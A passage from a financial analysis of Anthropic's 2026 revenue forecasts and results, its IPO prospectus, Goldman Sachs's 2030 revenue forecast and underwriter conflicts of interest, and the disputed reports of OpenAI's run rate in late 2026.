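| November 2025 | 2028 | Best | Revenue | 70 | untested |
| December 2025 | End of 2026 | Not stated | Run rate | 32 | 81 on 31 October 2026 |
| Early 2026 | 2026 | Best | Revenue | 18 | 33.2 in the first nine months |
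| Early 2026 | 2027 | Best | Revenue | 55 | untested |
| Early 2026 | 2029 | Best | Revenue | 148 | untested |
| Spring 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Not stated | Revenue | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| August 2026 | 2028 | Not stated | Not stated | 190–200 | untested |

Anthropic booked more revenue in the first half of 2026 than its base case had forecast for all of 2027, passing that figure around June. By the end of September, its revenue for the year was $1.26 billion short of the best case for 2027, which was $34.5 billion. At its third-quarter average of $184 million a day, it would have closed that gap around 7 October.

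Shorter-term forecasts were no more accurate. At the beginning of 2026, the best case for that year's sales was $18 billion, and sales passed that by mid-July. Anthropic's run rate rose from $30 billion in April to $47 billion by late May, passing the $32 billion projected for December at least seven months early.

Sales will probably pass the $55 billion forecast for 2027 as well, and might come close to it this year. If the run rate had stayed at $81 billion after October, revenue for 2026 would be about $53 billion. To reach $55 billion this year, Anthropic needs fourth-quarter revenue of $21.8 billion, 28% more than in the third quarter.

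OpenAI raised its long-term forecasts while barely changing its near-term ones. Anthropic's forecast for 2028 also rose steeply, from $70 billion to nearly $200 billion in nine months, but its actual sales rose even faster. In late 2025 its annualized sales were about $8 billion, so reaching $70 billion in 2028 required sales to more than double every year. The newer forecast requires growth of at most 75% a year, so it is less ambitious than the earlier one.

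### What the prospectus settled about revenue

Before the filing, outsiders could not be sure what Anthropic's run rate measured. Augment pointed out that some companies annualise bookings (signed contracts) rather than revenue. Anthropic's formula counts only usage and subscription fees, so a large contract adds nothing until the customer starts using or paying for the service.

According to Ehsan, Anthropic warned that the run rate does not replace revenue under accounting rules, that it is not a forecast, that no outside party has verified it, and that holidays can move it. A 28-day window ending on 31 December includes Christmas, so multiplying its revenue by 13 treats the whole year as if it were equally quiet. A weak run rate at the end of 2026 could therefore reflect only programmers taking time off for the holidays.

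The first version of the prospectus had no accounts for the third quarter, but Anthropic stated in it that the quarter's revenue was 86 times that of the fourth quarter of 2024. Cape Fear Advisors used this ratio to calculate revenue of about $16.9 billion. A preliminary figure of $16.8 billion had already reached the press through investors, as in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $16.8 Billion Revenue Shapes Proposed IPO Debate* (2026). The amendment of 2 November gave the figure as $16,956 million.

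Some critics had accused Anthropic of hiding a bad quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought 26 days was too short to prepare full statements to the standard of a prospectus, and he expected them in the next amendment. They arrived a week after the first filing. He also repeated a leaked adjusted operating margin of 11% for the quarter, but the amendment reported 15%. The leak was accurate on revenue but much less accurate on profit, unless the two margins use different definitions.

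Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts gross revenue from sales through cloud partners because it considers itself the seller in each one, while OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate for some of its partner sales.

It is not public whether Anthropic's older forecasts also used gross revenue. If they used net revenue, comparing them with gross results overstates how far the company beat them, but only slightly. If the partners kept 20% of cloud sales (again an invented share), net revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would still be about $30 billion, far above the best-case forecast of $18 billion for the full year.

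### The customers behind the revenue

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan. That is roughly $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each, so losing one could cut sales by about 5%.

Below them is a much broader group of customers. In the twelve months to September 2026, according to Rijo, more than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them brought in over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million. Ehsan takes the wider base as a sign that revenue could hold up.

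But a customer can enter the count of large customers just by spending more. A company that spent $20,000 on Claude in one year and $180,000 in the next would appear as a new large customer, although it was already a customer. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers as a group were paying about nine times what they had paid a year earlier. Much of the growth evidently came from existing customers who used Claude far more. Because they pay mostly by usage, they can cut their spending as quickly as they increased it.

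### Why a profitable business reported a loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was one of the largest any company has recorded over six months. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion, under a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $900 billion, that 1% is worth $9 billion. Accounting rules can require the company to show the larger obligation on its balance sheet and record the $8 billion increase as a loss. No cash leaves the company, and the loss is large because investors have become more optimistic about it. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in late 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, so the charges were very large.

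The main measures of profit, in billions of dollars, can differ widely. The nine-month figures for net loss, fair-value charges and cash flow come from Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | First nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Adjusted operating income | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Operating income | −0.7 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
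| Fair-value charges on notes and similar items | −72.4 | −21.9 | −94.3 |
| Net income | −80.7 | −23.3 | −104.0 |
| Cash from operations | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.6 |

Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business. It excludes the fair-value charges, and Anthropic had a small operating loss. Adjusted operating income, which the company defines itself, also excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. These two items totalled about $3 billion in the third quarter, including $2 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations.

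The adjusted figure makes Anthropic's finances look somewhat better than they are, because employees who receive shares would otherwise want more cash, and issuing those shares leaves existing shareholders owning less of the company. But the net loss is a far more misleading guide to whether customers cover Anthropic's costs. The cash figures support the more favorable reading, since Tully calculates that Anthropic had about $3.45 billion left over in the first half even after buying equipment.

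Anthropic's profit forecasts were also too pessimistic. In the summer of 2025 it reportedly told investors not to expect a full year of profit before 2028. On the adjusted measure, 2026 will be profitable unless Anthropic makes a very large loss in the fourth quarter. For the year to be profitable on ordinary operating income, it needs a fourth-quarter profit of more than $1.26 billion. It made $974 million in the second quarter, after forecasting $559 million, so it could reach or miss that figure.

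### What the prospectus left open

Anthropic gave no revenue forecast, and its filing contains little that would help readers estimate future revenue precisely. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's compute contracts bind it for years, although its customers can leave at any time. Some businesses can predict next year's sales fairly well from signed contracts, but Anthropic's sales depend mainly on how much customers choose to use Claude and what they pay for it.

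Prices are also uncertain. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts that came with new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Cheaper models may attract enough extra use to make up for this, but seven quarters of rapid growth, with new models arriving throughout, are not enough to tell.

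The accounts also don't show how much it costs to serve an additional customer. Anthropic publishes a ratio it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by spending on compute and infrastructure. Sacra notes that this ratio does not establish a gross margin, since the spending covers more than answering customers' requests. A forecast of $200 billion in sales would imply $160 billion in gross profit at a gross margin of 80%, but $80 billion at 40%.

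Anthropic's website for prospective investors presented the most favourable comparisons. It highlighted that third-quarter revenue and the number of large customers were more than 12 times their level a year earlier, and that compute efficiency was more than four times as high. These figures are accurate, but compute efficiency had fallen from 2.08 to 1.72 since the previous quarter, a decline that readers could find only in the accounts.

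### Why the forecasts were too low

Companies have good reasons to give investors cautious forecasts, since beating a forecast makes the next funding round easier and missing one damages trust. Anthropic's managers may have expected more revenue than they forecast. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told *Fortune* that it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. *Fortune* (2026) called the remark prophetic.

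His company's projections didn't support that. OpenAI then had a run rate of about $21 billion and expected revenue of $30 billion in 2026. With steady growth it would have ended the year at a run rate of roughly $41 billion, compared with the $32 billion that Anthropic projected for itself. So Amodei either expected to beat his own company's projection by a wide margin or expected OpenAI to fall short. (Anthropic had passed OpenAI on reported run rates by August, Axios noted.)

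The quarterly results also show how conservative the best case for 2026 was. The table gives each quarter's recognised revenue and its growth from the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter | Added revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 0.79 | 111% | 0.41 |
| Third, 2025 | 1.38 | 76% | 0.60 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.06 | 49% | 0.68 |
| First, 2026 | 4.73 | 130% | 2.67 |
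| Second, 2026 | 11.56 | 144% | 6.82 |
| Third, 2026 | 16.96 | 47% | 5.40 |

Anthropic's revenue grew by 49% in the last quarter of 2025. Four more quarters at that rate would have brought in about $24.5 billion in 2026, but the company's best-case forecast was $18 billion, which required growth of only 34% a quarter. Growth had been slowing for two quarters, so it was reasonable to expect it to keep slowing, but odd to assume this in the best case.

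Caution explains at most part of the error. Even the $24.5 billion from simple continuation is well below the $33.2 billion that Anthropic booked in nine months. Its managers also behaved as if the demand surprised them. In the third quarter, the company spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If managers had privately expected sales of $50 billion in 2026, they would have had a strong reason to reserve cheaper capacity earlier.

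That argument is incomplete, because a company whose customers can leave may plan for less demand than it expects. Overpaying for extra chips hurts it less than owing money for chips nobody uses. Suppliers may also have had no cheap capacity to offer. Still, the purchases make it hard to believe that Anthropic had a secret forecast close to the eventual results.

The most likely source of the surprise is demand for AI programming tools. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) attributes the rise in the run rate from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months mainly to adoption by businesses and to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code had only just appeared when the company made its early 2025 forecasts. Similarly, OpenAI had not yet begun to sell ChatGPT when it made its forecast for 2023. An agent that works for hours uses far more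 computing than a person asking questions, and customers who pay by usage are charged for all of that computing.

But the product was no longer new in January 2026, and Anthropic still underestimated the next six months by a large margin. It knew that programmers liked the tool but apparently did not foresee how much more they would use it once it could do longer tasks. That explanation is consistent with existing customers spending nine times as much.

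Compute limits probably held the forecasts down in a less obvious way. If a company assumes that each dollar of compute will bring in about as much revenue as before, the capacity it has ordered limits its sales forecast. Tully reports a compute efficiency ratio of 0.69 for the fourth quarter of 2025 and 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on compute. At the earlier ratio, that spending would have brought in only $3.8 billion in revenue, a third of what the company booked.

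Anthropic could have raised the ratio by running models more cheaply, by using its chips more fully, or by devoting a larger share of its capacity to customers rather than research. The accounts do not separate these causes. Whatever the mix, a forecast based on the number of chips would have missed most of the growth, even if that number was right. No public evidence shows that Anthropic built its forecasts this way, so this explanation is more speculative than the other two.

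Unexpected demand therefore explains most of the error in the forecasts for 2026 and 2027, and caution explains why even the best cases allowed for so little of it. Anthropic's record doesn't show that its forecasts are always too low by a fixed factor. An analyst who doubled the August 2026 figure for 2028 because earlier forecasts had been half the result would be assuming that Anthropic had learned nothing from those forecasts and that another surprise of the same size was coming.

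### The slowdown in the third quarter

Simple extrapolation predicted Anthropic's revenue surprisingly well until the summer of 2026. Revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024 and about twelvefold in 2025. Another twelvefold increase would have meant about $55 billion for 2026, much closer to the likely result than Anthropic's own best case. Nobody seems to expect the same growth in 2027, which would bring revenue to about $650 billion, roughly Walmart's annual sales.

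The third quarter showed how suddenly such a trend can change. Another quarter of 144% growth would have brought revenue to $28.2 billion. Anthropic booked $17.0 billion, 40% less, and its quarterly revenue increase was smaller than the previous quarter's for the first time. The Information reported in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* that Anthropic told prospective investors about its rapid but slowing growth at a private meeting in San Francisco before the filing, and that some left expecting the company to restrain its hopes for the share price.

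Quarterly revenue understates how abruptly growth slowed because it averages over three months. The run rate rose by at least 38% in the roughly two months to the end of July, then by at most 9% over the next two.

Mowshowitz mainly blames the products. He says that users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Anthropic's stronger Fable model had problems over data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less in the third quarter. The 2025 figures support those claims only weakly. Growth fell between the second and third quarters, but it fell again in the fourth, when a summer lull should have ended.

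Lower prices account for only a small part of the change. If Anthropic had kept the $600 million it lost to price cuts and discounts, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, and the company would still have added less revenue than in the second quarter. A shortage of compute doesn't easily explain the change either, since spending on compute and infrastructure rose by nearly 80% during the quarter. But some of that money may have gone into training, so customers may still have had to wait for capacity.

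Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and the 14% jump in the run rate in October suggests he was right. Three months at that pace would raise the run rate by nearly half. The early 2026 forecast failed because growth sped up just after it had slowed. A mid-2026 forecast that assumed the spring's growth would last would also have failed, because growth then slowed. Reaching revenue of $195 billion in calendar 2028 from a run rate of $81 billion would take growth of about 70% a year. That is roughly the pace of August and September 2026, the slowest period between known run rates that year.

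## Goldman Sachs's forecast in the sale of Anthropic's shares

Goldman Sachs, a lead bank in Anthropic's share sale, forecast that Anthropic's revenue would be about $685 billion in 2030. Anthropic's own latest reported forecast was $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes Goldman's figure from a Bloomberg report of 10 November 2026, the day Anthropic began marketing the shares.

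The *Financial Times* had already published part of the forecast, which Goldman had given to a prospective investor. The Chinese financial journalist 鲍 (2026), in *高盛为Anthropic IPO强力背书*, reports that Goldman's researchers briefed investors orally instead of publishing a report, and takes this as a sign of how uncertain AI forecasts are. More likely, the researchers avoided a written report because, under American law, a note from a bank that is selling the shares can count as a prospectus and expose the bank to liability. Analysts at such banks usually brief investors orally for this reason.

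鲍 gives Bloomberg's yearly figures. They match the *Financial Times*'s, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays in *高盛预计Anthropic 2030年营收超6000亿美元，五年增长逾130倍* (2026). Both newspapers may have learned of the same briefing, so the match confirms only what Goldman told investors. In billions of dollars, the forecast was:

| Year | Revenue | Revenue growth | Operating income | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
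| 2025 (result) | 4.6 | – | −8.1 | – |
| 2026 | 52 | elevenfold | – | – |
| 2027 | 136 | 162% | −40.4 | −65.7 |
| 2028 | not reported | – | – | – |
| 2029 | 442 | 80% a year since 2027 | positive | not positive |
| 2030 | 685 | 55% | 65.2 | 33.6 |

Goldman expected 2030 to be Anthropic's first full year of positive free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates after paying for equipment and buildings. It expected Anthropic to receive $586 billion from businesses that year and about $100 billion from all other customers, while its spending on compute rose more than tenfold to nearly $400 billion.

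Goldman's forecasts of $685 billion in revenue and $400 billion in compute spending work out to $1.71 of revenue per dollar of compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. If Goldman counts compute spending as Anthropic does, it expects the company to buy ten times as much compute and earn about the same return on it as now. The assumption about return is modest, since revenue per dollar of compute more than doubled between late 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, but it is bold to assume that demand will grow enough to maintain that return.

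### What the forecast requires in 2026 and 2027

Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so Goldman's figure for the year leaves

$52 billion − $33.2 billion = $18.8 billion

for the fourth quarter, 11% more than in the third. By the time the forecast became public, much of that had already come in. The run rate of $81 billion at the end of October implies revenue of about $6.75 billion for that month. November and December then need to bring in only $6 billion each, 11% less than October. The 2026 figure was therefore fairly safe on the day it appeared, and Goldman will deserve little credit if it proves right.

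Anthropic would have to grow quickly to reach the 2027 forecast of $136 billion in revenue. If it starts the year at a run rate of $90 billion and grows by a constant percentage each month, it would have to end the year at a run rate of about $195 billion. That is the pace its own August forecast gave for 2028.

Goldman's forecast is closer to Anthropic's than Stanciuc suggests, because Anthropic's sales kept growing after August. If Goldman expected the same growth rate in 2028 and 2029, its missing figure for 2028 is about $245 billion. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion three months later, and raising the company's own $195 billion forecast by the same proportion gives $243 billion. Goldman may therefore have started from newer sales figures, and its forecast is bolder for the years after 2028.

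### How a forecast becomes a share price

Investors usually value established companies by their profits. For a fast-growing company with little profit, bankers often apply the revenue multiple of similar publicly traded companies to its revenue.

Wang (2026), in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, reported that bankers and investors were applying multiples to Anthropic's 2028 revenue forecast, although looking two years ahead is unusual. They compared Anthropic with companies including Palantir, a software company that traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and traded at 41.6 times. At Cloudflare's multiple, Goldman's forecast of $52 billion in 2026 revenue would value Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, which looks cheap by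 comparison, but only if Cloudflare's own price is reasonable.

The multiple also depends heavily on the year chosen:

| Revenue used | Revenue ($ billion) | $1.4 trillion ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | 67.8 | 21 |
| Anthropic's forecast for 2028 | about 195 | 7 |
| Goldman's forecast for 2030 | 685 | 2 |

A multiple of 2 is less of a bargain than it sounds, because the buyer has to wait four years for the revenue and bears the risk that it never comes. An investor who buys at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and wants a return of 15% a year needs the company to be worth about $2.4 trillion at the end of 2030. That is 3.6 times Goldman's revenue forecast and nearly 38 times its forecast of operating profit, before tax. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) put the average for large technology companies in the Nasdaq 100 at roughly 34 times the past year's earnings. So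 even if Goldman's forecast for 2030 is exactly right, the investor will get that return only if the market values Anthropic generously then.

If the multiple stays at about 2 times 2030 revenue, halving the forecast to $342.5 billion cuts the valuation from $1.4 trillion to $700 billion and the value of a share from $78 to $39. The multiple would probably fall too, because investors pay less for slower growth. Costs might not fall as fast as revenue. Revenue of $342.5 billion would not cover the compute bill in Goldman's forecast, and although Anthropic would buy less compute if demand were weak, it has already committed to buying a great deal.

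In June, PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, and gross margins of 40% to 50%, to justify its valuation at the time of $965 billion. Scaled up in proportion, the asking price of $1.4 trillion would require $500 billion to $650 billion of revenue. Goldman's forecast is slightly above the top of that range, so it was just high enough to make the asking price look reasonable. That could be a coincidence, but it's a good reason to ask what Goldman stood to gain.

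### Goldman's interest in the sale

Goldman and Morgan Stanley led the group of underwriters, the banks that buy new shares from a company and resell them to investors. Each took on 20.5% of the offering and earned $113 million, according to *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece* (Chittum, 2026). All the banks together earned at least $550 million. The total probably rose afterwards, because the underwriters used their option to buy 15% more shares.

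Goldman also had an older financial interest in Anthropic through one of its investment arms, Growth Equity at Goldman Sachs Alternatives. Anthropic (2025) listed the fund among its significant investors when it raised money at a valuation of $183 billion. If the fund kept its shares, a successful public offering made them worth several times as much.

A lead underwriter has a reason not to seek the highest possible price, because the investors who buy the shares are also its clients and want a bargain. A high forecast with a moderate price pleases both sides, since the company sells all the shares on offer and the buyers expect to profit. Anthropic's offering roughly followed this pattern. The company first proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 and eventually sold 1.127 billion at $83, according to Anthropic (2026). The shares closed 17% higher on the first day of trading.

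### What research finds about underwriters' analysts

Economists have studied this conflict of interest since the 1990s, and most of the evidence counts against the banks. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Roni Michaely and Kent Womack, 1999) examined 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the year after a buy recommendation, shares that the underwriters' own analysts recommended did about 18 percentage points worse than shares that other banks' analysts recommended. The underwriters knew more about these companies than any other outsider, so their recommendations should have done better if that knowledge had outweighed the conflict of interest.

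*Comparing the Stock Recommendation Performance of Investment Banks and Independent Research Firms* (Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy and Brett Trueman, 2007) found that from 1996 to mid-2003, buy recommendations from independent firms, which do no banking, earned almost 8 percentage points a year more than those from investment banks. For companies that had recently sold shares, the gap was almost 22 points in the years after the technology crash of 2000. But the banks' hold and sell recommendations did better than the independent firms', so the gap was not due to banks employing worse analysts.

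These studies are about analysts' recommendations, whereas Goldman's figures are forecasts. In *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations* (1998), Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols found that underwriters' analysts predicted faster long-term growth than other analysts did, but their forecasts of near-term earnings were generally no higher. That makes sense, because a company's accounts soon expose an inflated forecast for the current year, while few people check a long-term one. Goldman's forecast could likewise be cautious for 2026 and far too high for 2030.

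Regulators have since tried to separate the two roles. In 2003 ten banks, including Goldman and Morgan Stanley, agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that banking business had influenced their research. Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, bars bankers from supervising analysts or deciding their pay, and bars banks from promising favourable research to win a deal. It also bars analysts from joining a company's roadshow. They may brief investors separately, as Goldman's did, but not with bankers or the company's managers present, and their briefings must be fair and balanced.

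The reforms seem to have helped, though not completely. Ohad Kadan and colleagues found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009) that analysts at underwriting banks were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. No rule can remove the basic incentive, because analysts know who their bank's clients are without being told.

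There are also good reasons to take Goldman's analysts seriously. Companies normally brief the underwriters' analysts before an offering, and Wang mentions that Anthropic was planning a day for analysts. Goldman's analysts may therefore have learned more about customers, prices and the delivery of compute than the prospectus discloses. They also forecast a loss of $40.4 billion for 2027, although Anthropic's operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was only $1.3 billion. An analyst who cared only about selling shares would be unlikely to forecast such a large loss.

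Concern for its reputation should also discourage Goldman from inflating its 2027 figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026) points out that investors would measure any shortfall against the numbers Goldman had given them. The deterrent is much weaker for the 2030 figure, because by then the analysts may have revised it many times or moved to other jobs.

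### A valuation one tenth as large

New Constructs, an investment research firm, called the offering the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026" and said that Anthropic could be worth as little as $144 billion. The firm argued that a $2 trillion valuation would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035 (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*).

The $144 billion valuation comes from the lowest of several scenarios. *Anthropic's $2tn IPO bet divides analysts* (Mawson, 2026) gives the assumptions behind them. New Constructs assumed that Anthropic's revenue would grow by 1,000% in 2026 and 100% in 2027, or to about $50 billion and then $101 billion. If revenue then grew by 20% a year, the shares would be worth $144 billion, but if it grew by 36% a year, they would be worth $1.1 trillion. To justify a $2 trillion valuation, revenue would have to reach about $3.6 trillion by 2035.

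New Constructs and Goldman nearly agree about 2026, differ moderately about 2027, and differ widely after that. At 20% growth, revenue in 2030 would be about $175 billion, a quarter of Goldman's figure. At 36% growth, it would be about $255 billion, still well under half of Goldman's figure, yet that scenario gives a value only about a fifth below the $1.4 trillion that Anthropic was seeking. So an investor could think the price was roughly fair without believing Goldman's forecast, but had to believe that fast growth would continue well into the 2030s.

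New Constructs had no part in the sale, so it had neither Goldman's conflict of interest nor its access. It published its analysis on 6 October, before the prospectus, using 2025 figures and leaks. It warned that two customers had provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but in the first nine months of 2026 no customer provided more than 10%. New Constructs sells sceptical research, so it also benefits from the attention that a phrase like "most ridiculous" attracts.

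### The forecasts for SpaceX and xAI

Five months earlier, Goldman had led the share sale of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns the AI developer xAI. Wang reports that the projections circulating before that sale extended as far as 2029, but the banks' analysts looked further ahead. Moadel (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Predicts SpaceX Revenue Will Surge 100X By 2030*, cites the *Financial Times* for Goldman's forecast. Goldman expected SpaceX's AI revenue to rise from $3.2 billion in 2025 to $15.6 billion in 2026, $34.5 billion in 2027 and $322 billion in 2030, when it would make up about two thirds of the company's total revenue.

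Most of the growth again comes late. SpaceX's AI revenue would have to more than double every year from 2027 to 2030, while Goldman's forecast for Anthropic requires growth of about 71% a year over the same period. Yet Anthropic had a successful product and xAI was struggling. Moadel notes that xAI lost $6.4 billion in 2025, that all ten of Musk's co-founders had left, and that SpaceX had rented an underused data centre to Anthropic.

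Another bank, Evercore ISI, expected $331 billion of AI revenue in 2030, within 3% of Goldman's figure, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *SpaceX 1.8万亿美元估值不贵？* (2026). Two independent teams would be unlikely to agree so closely on a hundredfold increase. Both probably relied on the same guidance from SpaceX, in which case the second forecast adds little evidence to the first. Evercore expected AI revenue to more than double again in 2031, to $755 billion.

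Goldman's two forecasts add up to about $1 trillion in AI revenue for Anthropic and SpaceX in 2030. For comparison, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500 index had a combined $2.4 trillion in revenue in the last full year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Readies Over $30 Trillion Revenue Forecast for Investors*. That total for Anthropic and SpaceX counts some money twice if Anthropic still rents computing from SpaceX in 2030. Even so, both forecasts can come true only if the market grows enough to support two rivals on this scale, alongside OpenAI and Google.

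The $30 trillion in PYMNTS's headline is an estimate of Anthropic's total addressable market, not a revenue forecast. It covers everything that customers might spend, with any seller, on the kinds of work AI could help with. SpaceX had claimed a market of $26.5 trillion, mostly in AI. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, said the AI part was "reaching the end of what's plausible and pushing beyond". Goldman's forecast of $685 billion is about 2% of Anthropic's supposed market, but the low percentage doesn't make that revenue any easier to win.

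### What later share prices can show

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The following week they fell as low as $73.85, and on 30 November they closed at $106.45 (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). By 4 December they stood about 45% above the offer price, Forlini reported.

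To turn these prices into valuations, divide $1.4 trillion by the $78 at the top of the original range, which gives about 17.9 billion shares, counting stock options. The offer price then valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion and the first day's close at about $1.75 trillion. (Chittum gives $1.27 trillion for the same close and calls it fully diluted, which should mean that it counts options too. But at $97 a share it implies only about 13 billion shares, which doesn't fit a valuation of $1.4 trillion at $78.)

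A rise after the listing is poor evidence for Goldman's forecast. The company's value rose by 44% between its low in late November and the close on 30 November. If that value had stayed at 2.04 times expected 2030 revenue, investors would have had to raise their 2030 forecast from about $650 billion to $935 billion within days, and nobody learned that much about 2030 in a week. AiSeek mentions an earlier, wider fall in technology shares and a debate about Anthropic's spending and proposals to slow AI development. These can all move the price without changing anyone's revenue forecast.

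The public offering also covered only about 6% of the company, and existing shareholders usually have to wait months before they can sell, even if they doubt the forecast. With so few shares available, the most enthusiastic buyers can push up the price.

The banks priced Anthropic's shares at $83, and the shares rose $14 on the first day. The finance professor Jay Ritter estimated that selling at $83 cost Anthropic roughly $20 billion, as Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*. Multiplying the rise by the 1.44 billion shares sold, including those in a private sale to Google, Nvidia and other companies, gives the same amount. So Goldman's forecast didn't lead the first buyers to pay more than the market price, at least on that day. But some of those who bought in the market that day may have heard the same forecast.

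Share prices will become more informative when Anthropic reports results. If it announces fourth-quarter revenue of $22 billion and the shares fall, investors were probably expecting more, or disliked something else in the report. Even then, the price reflects only what investors expect, and they can all be wrong. Anthropic's 2027 accounts will be the first serious check on Goldman's revenue forecast and the accompanying $40.4 billion loss. If Anthropic books $136 billion that year, its revenue will still have to grow fivefold in three years to reach $685 billion.

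## OpenAI's two revenue figures and missed target in late 2026

OpenAI has no listed shares and publishes no accounts, so outsiders have little to check its reported sales against. On 29 September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). On 8 October, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Both figures were supposed to describe OpenAI's sales at about the same time.

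### Where the $70 billion came from

Mills's sources said OpenAI's run rate had grown by more than 70% since the start of July. Sales to businesses had more than doubled, and the consumer business had added more revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025. Mills did not say how sales through cloud partners were counted in the $70 billion.

Dina collects the conflicting accounts that reporters later gave of who produced the figure. The *Financial Times* attributed it to "attempts by OpenAI's own investors to produce a direct comparison" with Anthropic, and a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information's source blamed one unnamed investor, who made an estimate after Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. But Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the figure to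 investors at a separate event.

These accounts are compatible if Friar gave a growth rate and a listener did the multiplication. The latest published run rate was then $40 billion, for mid-August, and

$40 billion × 1.7 = $68 billion.

*AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the earlier figure as exactly $68 billion. If the investor reached it by adding Friar's 70% growth to the mid-August figure of $40 billion, the calculation was wrong. The 70% was measured from the end of June, so this counts six weeks of growth twice. The $40 billion was also too high, because it included revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to its cloud customers, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

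According to OpenAI's investor documents, third-quarter growth was 77%. Dividing the September run rate of about $50 billion by 1.77 gives about $28 billion at the end of June. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, reports second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or $26.8 billion annualized, which is consistent with that estimate. If the run rate had instead grown by 70% to reach $70 billion, it would have been $41 billion at the end of June, about 50% above the second quarter's annualized revenue.

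Third-quarter revenue also supports the $50 billion figure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report of 50% growth between the second and third quarters. If that refers to revenue, OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter. It would have taken in about $9.5 billion if its run rate grew steadily from $28 billion to $50 billion during the quarter, and $13.6 billion if it grew from $41 billion to $70 billion.

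The reported run rates for 2026, with the end-of-June figure calculated as above, are:

| Date the figure describes | Run rate ($ billion) | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | about 20 | Reuters |
| April | about 24 | press reports |
| End of June | about 28 | calculated from OpenAI's growth rate |
| End of July | about 30 | OpenAI's investor documents |
| Mid-August | over 40 | press reports, including lapsed Microsoft revenue |
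| September | almost 70 | disputed |
| End of September | almost 50 | OpenAI's investor documents |
| End of November | about 50 | *Wall Street Journal* sources |
| End of December | 70 or more | OpenAI's forecast of October |

The July figure comes from 鲍, in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*. On these numbers, nearly all of the third quarter's growth came in August and September.

### Whether partner sales can explain the gap

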